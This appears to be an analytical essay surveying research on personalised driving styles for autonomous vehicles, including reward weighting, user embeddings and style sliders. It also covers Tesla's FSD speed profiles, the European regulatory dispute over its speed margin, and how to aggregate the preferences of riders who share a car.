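*Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes SimLingo, a network that drives by imitation, to respond to remarks such as "I'm late for work". The network receives the front camera image, the car's speed and position, the next points on the route, the passenger's instruction and a description of the user. SimLingo outputs a speed and a steering angle, and an added part of the network makes a small correction to each.

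The reward for training on instructions is a weighted sum:

R = w₁ × safety + w₂ × efficiency + w₃ × comfort

Safety is 1 if the time to collision is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Comfort is 1 if steering and acceleration stay within limits. Efficiency is exp(−α × |speed − preferred speed|), which is highest at the preferred speed and falls by the same amount whether the car drives 2 m/s too fast or too slowly.

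Wang and colleagues wrote nine instructions for each of 20 driving scenarios, covering three styles at three levels of directness. For each instruction, a large language model such as GPT-5 proposes the three weights, the preferred speed and the thresholds, and experts review these values. An aggressive instruction leads to a higher weight on efficiency, a higher preferred speed and a shorter permitted time to collision.

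The passenger does not help choose these numbers. Suppose the language model translates "I'm late" into the brisk weights (1, 0.3, 0.3) from the overtaking example, but this passenger's weights when late are (1, 0.5, 0.5). The car learns to overtake briskly, which has a cost of 6.5 under the passenger's weights, when the gentle overtake would have had a cost of 5.5.

Training uses group relative policy optimisation. The network proposes four actions for the same situation, and training makes those with above-average reward more likely. Suppose the car is behind the truck, and the network proposes staying there once, overtaking gently twice and overtaking briskly once. Under the brisk weights, the costs are 8.6, 4.5, 4.5 and 4.3, which average 5.5. Staying behind is 3.1 worse than average, while the gentle and brisk overtakes are 1.0 and 1.2 better. Training therefore strongly discourages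 staying behind but only slightly favours brisk overtaking over gentle. The method also divides these differences by their spread, so doubling every weight has no effect, just as in a planner.

Once training ends, the car no longer uses the reward weights. It receives only the instruction, and the network responds according to what it learned. If the experts later decide that "I'm late" should lead to gentler driving, they have to change the reward and fine-tune the network again.

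### What the instructions changed

Wang and colleagues tested the system on Bench2Drive, a benchmark in the CARLA simulator, and ended each route as soon as the car hit something. In the table, the first number in each cell is for aggressive instructions and the second for conservative ones.

| Model | Success rate (%) | Efficiency score | Comfort score | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
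| SimLingo | 65.8 / 65.6 | 248 / 239 | 18.6 / 27.0 | 7.66 / 7.21 |
| Three style labels | 60.9 / 62.0 | 257 / 242 | 16.8 / 23.7 | 7.23 / 6.82 |
| Fine-tuned, fixed weights | 71.0 / 71.1 | 253 / 247 | 15.9 / 21.9 | 7.86 / 7.75 |
| Fine-tuned, adapted weights | 67.4 / 71.6 | 282 / 237 | 21.6 / 34.6 | 7.72 / 6.18 |

In the third row, the instruction still changed the thresholds, but the weights stayed at 0.35 for safety, 0.35 for efficiency and 0.30 for comfort. The car drove at nearly the same speed whatever the passenger asked for. With adapted weights, it drove 20 per cent slower under conservative instructions than under aggressive ones.

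The aggressive style also made the car fail about four more routes in every hundred than the conservative style did, a difference that hardly appeared with fixed weights. Wang and colleagues do not separate collisions from other failures. The higher failure rate is unsurprising, since safety is one term in the sum and an aggressive instruction loosens its threshold. A planner with hard constraints would at least limit how much safety a passenger could trade away.

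The same instruction also affects driving differently for different users. In emergency-braking scenes, an aggressive instruction raised the average speed from 8.1 to 9.6 m/s for one fast driver's profile, and the driving score fell from 95 to 84. For a cautious driver's profile, the speed rose only from 4.6 to 5.0 m/s and the score fell by two points.

Five people then watched clips and rated them from 0 to 10 on how well the car followed the instruction, how efficient and comfortable the driving was, and how safe it seemed. They gave the fine-tuned system the highest ratings for every style and type of scene.

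For all three models and all four types of scene, two of the five evaluators always rated the conservative clips highest, two the aggressive clips and one the neutral clips. Wang and colleagues do not discuss this pattern. Such consistent differences would be hard to explain if the ratings reflected only how well each clip followed its instruction, so the evaluators probably rated partly according to the driving they liked. This is the closest the study comes to measuring what people want, and it suggests that even five people can want quite different things.

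### Turning a driver into a vector

Instructions cover what a passenger wants at the moment. Wang and colleagues represent longer-term habits with a user embedding, a list of numbers that a network computes from a written profile. In their study, 30 drivers completed a questionnaire about their background, driving history and usual reasons for driving, and each then drove 20 scenarios in CARLA with a steering wheel and pedals.

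One network turns the profile into a vector, and another turns a short stretch of driving into a vector of the same kind. Training brings the two vectors from the same person together and pushes those from different people apart, by minimising

−log [exp(s(m, m)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(j, m)/τ)]

where s(j, m) is the similarity between driver j's profile and driver m's driving, and τ sets how sharply the formula separates the candidates. The fraction is the probability of picking the right profile for a stretch of driving, and it has the same exponential form as the noisy-choice model for preference queries. The car later needs only the written profile, so it can make a guess about someone whose driving it has never recorded.

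A second round of fine-tuning rewards the car for acting as the profiled driver did in the same situation. To make the network respond to the profile, training also includes copies of these scenes with the profile of the least similar driver and a rescaled version of the recorded action. The published formula for the rescaling appears to have its ratio upside down. If the recorded driver presses the accelerator twice as hard as the least similar driver, the formula doubles the pressure for the gentler driver's profile instead of halving it. This may only be an error in the text, because the finished system does drive more slowly for cautious profiles.

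To test the match, Wang and colleagues grouped the drivers by their recorded driving and checked how often a simulated drive fell into the right group. Ten evaluators also compared the simulated drives with the driver's own recordings and rated the similarity from 1 to 10.

| Driver | Right group | Similarity rating |
|---|---|---|
| D1, in the training data | 92% | 8.7 |
| D2, in the training data | 92% | 8.3 |
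| D3, new to the system | 83% | 7.8 |
| D4, new to the system | 83% | 8.0 |

Each percentage comes from 12 routes, so 92 per cent is 11 routes and 83 per cent is 10. The results for familiar and new drivers therefore differ by only one route. Being placed in the right group means that the driving resembles a type of driver, but two people in the same group could still drive differently.

The evaluators judged resemblance, and nobody asked the 30 drivers whether they would like to ride in the car. The students in Basu and colleagues' study wanted a car to drive the way they thought they drove, which was often not how they actually drove. A questionnaire might capture some of that self-image, but this system learns to match the answers to the person's recorded driving, so it may discard the part of the answers that better reflects the ride they want.

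### Giving the weights to the network

A network can also receive the reward weights as an input, along with information about the road. During training, each simulated drive can use a new set of weights, which also determines the reward for that drive. The network learns how the best driving changes with the weights, so an engineer or passenger can later change them without retraining. Behind the truck, such a network should overtake briskly with weights of (1, 0.3, 0.3) and stay behind with (0.5, 1.5, 1.5).

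This restores the adjustable weights of an ordinary planner, along with some of their problems. The passenger still has to find the right weights, and the network may respond poorly to combinations unlike those in its training. The network also learns to maximise a weighted sum, so even a perfectly trained one would never choose to wait and then overtake with plenty of room, because no set of positive weights selects that option.

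Wang and colleagues compared their system with one of this kind, MORL-PD, which takes a vector of preferences for speed and comfort. They calculated each driver's vector from measurements of that person's driving. MORL-PD's simulated drives fell into the right group on 25 to 58 per cent of routes, and evaluators gave them similarity ratings of 3.5 to 6.2. Wang and colleagues attribute their own system's better results to the richer information in its user profiles. A short vector can't describe everything about a driver, such as how much room they leave, but the comparison was between two complete systems, so other differences may have contributed. The comparison also tested how well MORL-PD copied each person's driving, although a passenger could set the weights for a style different from their own.

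### A slider for aggressiveness

STAGE lets the user set the driving style on a slider from −1 (conservative) to 1 (aggressive), with 0 for ordinary driving. Liu and colleagues, who built the system, object to instructions because "drive a bit faster" means different things to different people and models, and to fixed categories because many drivers fall between them.

The network learns to give each recorded moment a style value, its position on the slider's scale. It is trained on pairs of moments using the same noisy-choice model as preference queries, but a hand-written rule, instead of a person, labels which of the two is more aggressive. The rule adds points for speed and throttle. When another vehicle is within 20 metres, it also adds points for being close to that vehicle and for moving away from the lane line. Human comparisons would have cost more. Liu and colleagues note that users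 could change the rule or supply their own annotations.

The rule would probably rank the brisk overtake as most aggressive, then the gentle one, then staying behind, and this order is the same for everyone. A balanced passenger likes the gentle overtake best, then staying behind, then the brisk overtake. The slider can suit that passenger if they find the right position, but the car doesn't learn that position in training.

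Liu and colleagues collected the driving data in MetaDrive, a lightweight simulator, because aggressive driving in a real car could be dangerous. They asked drivers to vary their style. To measure style match, they computed the style values of a human drive, gave them to STAGE as input and checked whether the resulting drive had similar values. STAGE matched the values more closely than a system with three fixed styles did. But the test used STAGE's own style scale both to set the target and to measure the result, so it shows that the slider controls what the scale measures, but not that people would perceive the same style.

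Over 20 random simulated scenarios, STAGE safely completed an average of 92.1 per cent of the distance, compared with 83.4 per cent for a similar network without a style setting. The results varied a lot between scenarios, and if the runs were independent, the gap is only about 1.5 standard errors. Liu and colleagues report a single completion rate for STAGE, not one for each slider position, so we don't know how much safety a passenger would lose by moving the slider to 1.

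The paper acknowledges that the same slider position can feel different in different scenes. One setting might produce full acceleration from a standstill but a slow turn at a junction, so the user would have to keep adjusting it. Several values, such as one for gaps and one for speed, could in principle replace the slider, but training would need more data.

### Style in the scorer

Some neural models still choose from a list of trajectories, which gives engineers a place to add a score. Qiu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PLAN-S*, add a cost map, a grid over the road that marks where driving would be risky. It has four layers, for moving obstacles, areas off the road, fixed obstacles and good places to drive. For each of 256 candidate trajectories, the system reads the map at every point along the path:

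c = average of (moving + off-road + fixed − drivable)

new score = old score + λ × log(1 − σ(c))

where σ squeezes c into the range 0 to 1, and λ sets how much the map counts. A path through costly areas gets a lower score.

This is a weighted sum with weights of 1 and −1. The passenger's style changes the map, not the weights. In an example scene, a conservative setting enlarges the penalized areas around nearby vehicles and an aggressive one shrinks them, so a narrow pass beside the truck would lose more points under the conservative setting. An engineer can inspect the map before the car chooses a trajectory, whereas a style hidden inside a network is harder to inspect.

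Qiu and colleagues tested the system on recorded road scenes. On the nuScenes dataset, it reduced the share of planned trajectories that collided within three seconds from 0.43 to 0.25 per cent. On NAVSIM, it raised the overall score from 88.3 to 89.1, mainly by improving time to collision. A simpler hand-designed cost function scored higher, at 89.4.

The style setting made little difference to the NAVSIM score, which was 89.07 with it and 89.14 without it. The benchmark rewards generally good driving and cannot reward the style a passenger asked for, so this result doesn't show that the setting fails. Qiu and colleagues did not measure how well the driving matched the chosen style, and they write that a full evaluation would need people's preferences. In the NAVSIM tests, the style code came from the recorded car's motion, not from a passenger.

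The learned map did much better than the hand-designed cost on the 990 scenes where the original planner had scored worst (56 against 39), and slightly worse on easy scenes. Qiu and colleagues think the learned map adapts better to complicated situations. Part of the difference may come from how they selected the scenes, since a planner that behaves differently from the original will tend to do better on scenes where the original failed and worse on scenes where it succeeded.

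### Labels for recorded clips

In *StyleDrive*, Hao, Jing and colleagues (2025) labelled nearly 30,000 real driving clips from the United States and Singapore as aggressive, normal or conservative. They sorted the clips into 11 types of scene and wrote rules for each type, using measurements such as speed, acceleration and distance to the vehicle ahead. They also used a vision-language model, which answers questions about images and video, to classify each clip. A clip is labelled aggressive if either method rates it aggressive, conservative only if both rate it conservative, and normal otherwise.

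These labels describe a few seconds of driving, and the same driver may get all three. The crosswalk rules label a car conservative if its average speed is very low, for example below 2 m/s, but the car may be waiting in a queue. Zheng and colleagues criticize the dataset for this, writing that labels on slow or nearly stationary clips reflect the scene more than driving style.

StyleDrive's score for style match adapts the first version of the NAVSIM score in three ways:

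- The comfort limits are 20 per cent tighter for conservative clips and 20 per cent looser for aggressive ones.
- The shortest acceptable time to collision is 1.2 seconds for conservative clips, 1.0 for normal ones and 0.8 for aggressive ones.
- The progress score depends on how close the car's distance is to the human driver's.

For a planned distance d and a human distance h over four seconds, the progress score is

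max(1 − 1.2 × ((d − h)/r)², 0)

where r is between 3 and 7 metres, depending on h. If the human covered 30 metres, r is 6, so a car that covers 33 metres scores 0.7 and one that covers 36 scores zero. The score therefore measures similarity to the person in the recording, with safety and comfort limits that depend on the label. Hao and colleagues do not use passenger judgements to set those limits.

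Four driving networks received the style label as an extra input. Scores rose for three of them and fell for the simplest, which had no view of the road. DiffusionDrive, which scored highest, improved from 79.3 to 84.1.

Most of that gain did not require the right label during testing. When Hao and colleagues told the same trained network that every clip was conservative, it scored 83.9. Knowing each clip's label therefore added only 0.2 points. The other 4.6 came from some other effect of training with labels, which perhaps made the recordings less contradictory. The network's no-collision score was also slightly higher with the conservative setting (98.2) than with the aggressive one (97.4). The surrounding traffic did not react to the car in these tests, so they cannot show what happens when a long gap leads another driver to cut in.

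### Measuring a match with one driver

*Driving Like Yourself*, which first appeared as *Driving with a Thousand Faces*, treats each person's driving as a separate style. Its 50 drivers each drove four one-kilometre routes in CARLA, two routes eight times and the other two twice, for a total of 55 hours. The repeated drives can be used to measure how much one person's driving varies, and a good copy should fall within that range.

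The researchers describe each drive with the ten indicators that differ most between drivers. They then measure how far apart two sets of drives are with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistic that compares whole distributions, and convert it to a similarity score:

similarity = 1 / (1 + MMD)

Identical distributions score 1, and an MMD of 0.25 gives a score of 0.8. The indicators are scaled separately for each route, since 80 km/h may be aggressive in town but conservative on a highway.

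Choosing the indicators that differ most between drivers makes sense for recognising drivers, but is less suitable for pleasing passengers, who may care a lot about something most drivers do alike. If everyone in the sample braked equally hard, the measure would leave out braking, and a car could score as a perfect match while braking in a way no passenger enjoys.

To copy a driver's style, the researchers train a style reward model on that person's trajectories and use it to fine-tune only the last part of the network, which outputs the trajectory. They leave the rest unchanged to preserve the car's general driving ability. They report that the success rate stayed about the same in their simulated tests.

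Zheng and colleagues take their styles from other software. They treat six existing planners as six drivers and train a small add-on to their own network to imitate each one. For a given scene, the difference that the add-on makes to the network's internal description of the scene is the style direction:

styled description = ordinary description + strength × style direction

A strength of 0 leaves the car's driving unchanged and 1 applies the full style. The system can also blend several styles, for example 60 per cent of one planner and 40 per cent of another.

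Harshness is measured separately from the NAVSIM score. It averages the car's peak acceleration, braking and jerk relative to a human driver's, so the human scores 0. One unit is one standard deviation across the planners and the human.

| Setting | NAVSIM score | Comfort component | Harshness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 94.8 | 99.9 | 0 |
| No added style | 91.2 | 100 | 0.47 |
| GTRS style | 90.3 | 100 | 0.05 |
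| DiffusionDriveV2 style | 94.1 | 100 | 3.24 |
| 60/40 blend of DiffusionDriveV2 and GTRS | **95.4** | 100 | 2.66 |

The best-scoring blend scores higher than the human on the benchmark but drives much more harshly. It still gets full marks on the comfort component, which is pass or fail. An engineer who selected a style by this score alone would pick one of the harshest available, which would be worse for a passenger who wanted a smooth ride.

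### What the systems learn to match

| System | What it learns to match | Where it was tested |
|---|---|---|
| Drive My Way, profiles | The user's recorded driving | CARLA |
| Drive My Way, instructions | A language model's idea of the request, reviewed by experts | CARLA |
| *Driving Like Yourself* | The user's recorded driving | CARLA |
| STAGE | A rule's ranking of aggressiveness | MetaDrive |
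| PLAN-S | No measured style target | Recorded road scenes |
| StyleDrive | The label and human trajectory of each clip | Recorded road scenes |
| Composable Driving Style | Six other planners | Recorded road scenes |

None of these systems learns directly from a passenger's judgement of a ride, and none of the results in the table come from riders on real roads. The recorded scenes contain real traffic, but the car's response is only computed in software. Wang and colleagues cite one system that was tested in field experiments, Talk2Drive, which used GPT-4 to turn passengers' commands into driving decisions. It reduced how often people took over the driving in simple junction and parking scenarios with little traffic.

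The choice of target matters because many people want to be driven more gently than they drive. STAGE assumes that users will want a car that drives much as they do, and the two systems that copy recorded driving make the same assumption in practice. A higher similarity score can therefore mean a worse ride for someone who drives more briskly than they want to be driven.

Learning from people's ratings would be a more direct approach. Zheng and colleagues mention TrajHF, which fine-tunes a trajectory model using human feedback. In such a method, people compare or rate trajectories, a second network learns to predict their judgements, and training favours trajectories with high predicted ratings. The result still depends on who does the rating, and a single reward model trained on raters who disagree may suit none of them, as with a model trained on recordings from a mixed group of drivers.

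A developer could instead keep an adjustable control like STAGE's and use a few preference queries to find each passenger's setting. The passenger would compare rides at two settings, and the program would narrow the range after each answer. A rule could define aggressive driving for everyone, while the queries would find how much of it each passenger wants. With only one control, though, the car still could not give a passenger both short gaps and gentle braking.

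## Driving modes in products, and the limits on passenger choice

Tesla sells a control much like the sliders in the research systems. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes while a person in the driver's seat watches the road and stays ready to take over. In the United States, that person can choose from five speed profiles. The table paraphrases the profile descriptions from the owner's manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*.

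| Profile | What the driver should expect |
|---|---|
| Sloth (default) | Speeds under the limit |
| Chill | Slower lanes and very few lane changes |
| Standard | Normal speed, adjusted to the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | Higher speed and more lane changes |
| Mad Max | Higher speed than Hurry, with frequent lane changes |

The page gives no speeds, following distances or rates of lane changing. A driver behind the slow truck can guess that Mad Max is more likely to overtake than Chill, but not how fast the car will go or how close it will get to the truck. The car's speed also depends on posted limits, navigation data, nearby traffic and records from other Teslas, so one profile can produce different speeds on similar roads. Tesla does not explain on the page how a profile alters the planner. A profile could change a weight, a limit or an input to a neural network.

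### One control for speed and style

Tesla has offered a choice of driving styles since version 10.3 of its FSD test software, which had Chill, Average and Assertive modes. According to InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Now Has Selectable Modes*, Average and Assertive allowed rolling stops, in which the car illegally passes a stop sign without stopping completely.

In April 2025, Tesla still gave drivers two separate settings. The profile (Chill, Standard or Hurry) determined how relaxed or urgent the driving was, and an offset determined what percentage above the speed limit the car could go. Tesla merged the two in October 2025. According to Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, a copy of the release notes, a more assertive profile now brings a higher maximum speed. The scroll wheel that used to adjust the offset now changes the profile. Drivers can no longer choose a higher speed with few lane changes,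 because the faster profiles increase both.

Many owners objected. In August 2026, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, indicated that the maximum-speed setting would not return and called it an "anti pattern", according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026). He said Tesla was working to fit FSD more closely to each driver's preferences. Some owners said they switched the system off because it drove at the wrong speed.

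The profiles also change between software updates. Some owners complained that Standard was too fast, while others found that even Mad Max sometimes drove below the limit. When a company retunes a profile, a passenger's regret can rise even if their preferences and chosen setting stay the same. If companies published figures for each profile, owners could at least see what had changed.

In Europe, Tesla replaces the American profiles with two functions, according to Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026), a Reuters story. Contextual Max Speed adapts the car's speed to the traffic around it, and Speed Offset lets the driver allow speeds above the legal limit. Speed Offset is easier to check than a profile, because a setting of 10 per cent on a 100 km/h road limits the car to 110 km/h.

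TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish* explains that nobody in the United States approves driver-assistance software before its release, while in Europe an authority tests every update and can reject it.

### Who bears the cost of a driving mode

Passengers have a strong claim to choose how the car drives because they feel the braking and bear any delays. They also want different driving styles, so no single default can suit all of them. People who dislike how the car drives will turn the system off, which can undermine any safety benefit it has.

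But some of the effects fall on people outside the car. In the overtaking example, the passenger with brisk weights prefers the brisk overtake (C) to the gentle one (B) by 0.2, and C raises closeness from 2 to 5. Suppose each unit of closeness harms other road users by 0.1, in the same units as the passenger's lost time. C then harms them by 0.3 more than B does, which exceeds the passenger's gain, but a planner that served only the passenger would still choose C.

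Small differences in speed matter across a whole road network. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation, has estimated that lowering average speed by 1 km/h on all EU roads could save about 2,000 lives a year, a figure cited in the conclusions of a 2020 seminar hosted by the Global Road Safety Facility (2023). The estimate covers all traffic, so it cannot be used to calculate the risk from one car's setting, but it suggests that a popular driving mode could do harm even if each driver who chose it added very little risk.

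Traffic law also limits the passenger's choice. Tesla addresses this by having a human driver who supervises the system and can overrule it. On the same manual page that describes Mad Max, Tesla tells the owner, "You are driving Model S at all times." IT之家 points out that the owner pays the fine if FSD breaks a speed limit. The driver therefore has a reason to choose a lawful speed, but no longer has a setting for an exact speed.

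This answer also depends on the driver paying attention. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that the driver told investigators he had been asleep with FSD engaged, although they had not confirmed that it was active. The article also describes automation complacency, the tendency to become less vigilant when a system handles routine driving well.

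Carmakers have their own reasons to restrict what people can choose. If a car in an aggressive mode injures someone, a jury may ask why the company offered that mode. Insurance Business' *Tesla's 'Mad Max' mode draws scrutiny* quotes a warning that "this is the language of a nuclear verdict", meaning an exceptionally large jury award. The warning is a prediction, and the article is about a regulator's inquiry, not a lawsuit over the mode.

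### American regulators and Mad Max

On 24 October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) said it was seeking information from Tesla about its Mad Max driver assistance mode. Some drivers had reported on social media that cars in this mode could exceed posted speed limits (Shepardson, 2025, *Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode*, Reuters). The agency added that the person behind the wheel was fully responsible for driving the car and obeying traffic law.

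Tesla still offered the Mad Max profile in August 2026. NHTSA has opened larger investigations of FSD, but they don't concern whether Tesla may offer an aggressive mode. One, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles, examines whether the system recognises poor visibility and warns the driver. Another, opened in October 2025, concerns possible traffic violations such as running red lights.

Robotaxis make it harder to hold a driver responsible. NHTSA is reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. The agency estimates the affected fleet at about 1,000 vehicles (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). The fleet includes the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger could not take over and slow it down.

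The petition reached NHTSA on 23 September 2026, and the agency opened its review on 9 October. The evidence is three social media videos and, by the agency's count, four incidents, with no reported crashes or injuries. According to UA.News' *NHTSA considers Tesla robotaxi school-zone speeding petition*, the agency has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to open a formal investigation. The petition concerns how fast the cars drive, not a mode that passengers choose. But if an operator offered robotaxi passengers a faster mode, it could not say, as Tesla does for FSD, that a human driver was supervising.

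### Europe's dispute over the speed margin

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD in April 2026 after more than a year and a half of tests. It stressed that the car is not self-driving and that the driver must remain in control. At the time, the driver could set a margin of up to 50 per cent above the speed limit.

Other countries disagreed about whether the driver's responsibility was enough. An Estonian official told Reuters that speeding remained a concern but that Estonia had approved the system because the driver keeps ultimate responsibility, as Claims Journal reported. The Swedish Transport Administration recommended voting against the system unless the speeding function was removed, according to World Auto Forum's *Sweden may oppose Tesla’s supervised self-driving tech in Europe over speeding concerns*. In June, the separate body that represents Sweden in the EU committee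 was still working out its position.

Finland's transport agency, Traficom, also noted that a speed setting that adapts to other traffic departs from current legislation. Contextual Max Speed might base the car's speed on surrounding traffic that is speeding, so the car could speed even if the driver has not chosen a high margin.

RDW said in June that nearly 40,000 Teslas had covered about 24 million kilometres on Dutch roads "without any relevant incidents". That is about 600 kilometres per car, and the total does not separate driving above the speed limit from the rest, so it provides little evidence about the speed margin.

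A Belgian road-safety group tested the system around Brussels and found that it exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones tested and attempted to pass cyclists illegally (Sinkewicz, *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits*, 23 September 2026). Lautier, in *Tesla : fini le pilote automatique à 150 km/h*, reports speeding on 55 per cent of the tested 30 km/h stretches. The campaign group's choice of streets may not represent ordinary driving, but the result shows that the system did not treat the limit as a hard constraint.

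On 29 September, ETSC called on the EU to reject both speed functions, arguing in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) that the offset was unlawful. A week later, Germany's transport minister announced a compromise with Tesla that capped the margin at 10 per cent, and promised to support approval across the EU.

RDW approved the change on 3 November, along with a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving. RDW, quoted in Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026), describes the margin as a departure from the limit for when safety and traffic flow require it. The margin now returns to zero every time the car starts, so a European driver has to choose to exceed the limit on each trip. The other speed functions are off by default. In the United States, the car keeps the last profile the driver selected, so a driver can choose the Mad Max profile once and use it for months.

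Despite the cap, France has said it will not authorise the system as it stands, and Sweden still wants no margin at all. EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the population. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reported that the committee had postponed its meeting to 15 December 2026. The draft agenda allows for a vote.

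As of 2 December, the vote on EU-wide approval of Tesla's system had not taken place. According to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*, the European Commission had confirmed that Tesla must make further safety-related changes before any such approval. If the EU rejects the system, the Dutch approval will lapse after six months, and countries that relied on it will have to withdraw their own approvals.

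### Fixing safety and law, and adjusting the rest

A common compromise is to fix safety and legal requirements for everyone and let the passenger adjust only the rest. The planner can treat the fixed requirements as hard constraints or top-ranked rules, then use the passenger's weights to choose among the trajectories that satisfy them.

In the overtaking example, a limit of 4 on closeness rules out the brisk overtake. The brisk passenger gets the gentle one and loses only 0.2, while the balanced and cautious passengers lose nothing. With a limit of 1.5, the car has to stay behind the truck. The brisk passenger then loses 4.3 and the balanced passenger 2. Either limit could be called a safety rule, but the second removes almost all of the passengers' choice.

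Speed is a difficult case because one setting affects travel time, comfort and risk to others. The table applies three margins from the European dispute to a 30 km/h zone. Impact energy is the car's kinetic energy, which rises with the square of its speed.

| Margin | Who accepted or sought it | Top speed | Time saved per km | Impact energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Swedish Transport Administration | 30 km/h | 0 s | 1.00 |
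| 10% | Germany, and RDW since November | 33 km/h | 11 s | 1.21 |
| 50% | RDW's original approval | 45 km/h | 40 s | 2.25 |

A 10 per cent speed margin saves the passenger 11 seconds per kilometre, but a collision at the higher speed would involve 21 per cent more energy. These figures are not enough to determine whether the time saved is worth the extra risk, much of which would fall on pedestrians, who save no time.

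The best argument for a margin is that a car moving much more slowly than the surrounding traffic can create risks. RDW's appeal to safety and traffic flow fits this argument. But if safety is the reason, the right margin depends on the traffic, and there is no obvious reason for it to depend on how rushed the driver is. A fixed percentage also lets the car exceed the limit on an empty road, unless the software checks that the traffic requires it.

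A speed cap can also become the normal speed for passengers who put a high weight on time, because the planner will drive at or near the cap whenever the road allows. Lowering the cap then slows their ride, however carefully the company has learned their preferences, but makes no difference to passengers who want to go slower.

It is just as hard to say how much of a car's following distance is needed for safety and how much is a matter of taste. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h and takes half a second to react when the vehicle ahead brakes. If both vehicles brake equally hard, the car needs a gap of about 14 metres to avoid a collision. If the vehicle ahead can brake at 8 m/s² and the car at only 6 m/s², the car needs about 30 metres.

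An engineer who makes the first assumption can let passengers choose a 20-metre gap for comfort, while one who makes the second has to forbid it. The difference comes from a judgement about which emergencies the car must be able to handle, and passengers' preferences do not help an engineer make that judgement.

Even so, the compromise probably works well for many passengers. Those who want a gentler ride can have smoother acceleration and fewer lane changes without exceeding a speed limit, though passengers who want to arrive sooner give up more.

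In Europe, the 10 per cent cap came from an agreement between Tesla and the German transport ministry. In *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, ETSC complains that the EU committee meets in private and that outside groups have no formal chance to ask questions or comment. Pedestrians and cyclists are represented only through their governments, although they bear part of the risk.

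### Riders who share a car

People in the same car can also disagree. Tesla links the speed profile to the driver's saved settings, so the driver effectively chooses for everyone on board. In a robotaxi, none of the riders is the driver, so none can claim the choice on that basis.

Suppose one rider behind the slow truck has brisk weights (1, 0.3, 0.3) and another has cautious weights (1, 3, 3). Suppose also that a lost minute matters equally to both, so their regrets can be added.

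| Option | Brisk rider's regret | Cautious rider's regret | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay behind | 4.3 | 0 | 4.3 |
| B, overtake gently | 0.2 | 4 | **4.2** |
| C, overtake briskly | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The gentle overtake has the lowest total regret, although it is neither rider's first choice. It also has the lowest regret for whichever rider is worse off. A rule that always follows the most cautious rider would keep the car behind the truck and give the brisk rider a regret of 4.3.

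If the riders state their own weights, a small misstatement could change the result. The cautious rider could claim weights of 3.1 on discomfort and closeness instead of 3. The total for the gentle overtake would rise to 4.5, and the car would stay behind, as that rider wanted. The brisk rider has a similar reason to understate how much they mind a rough ride. Asking each rider to compare trajectories would not remove the incentive, since they could exaggerate through their choices too.
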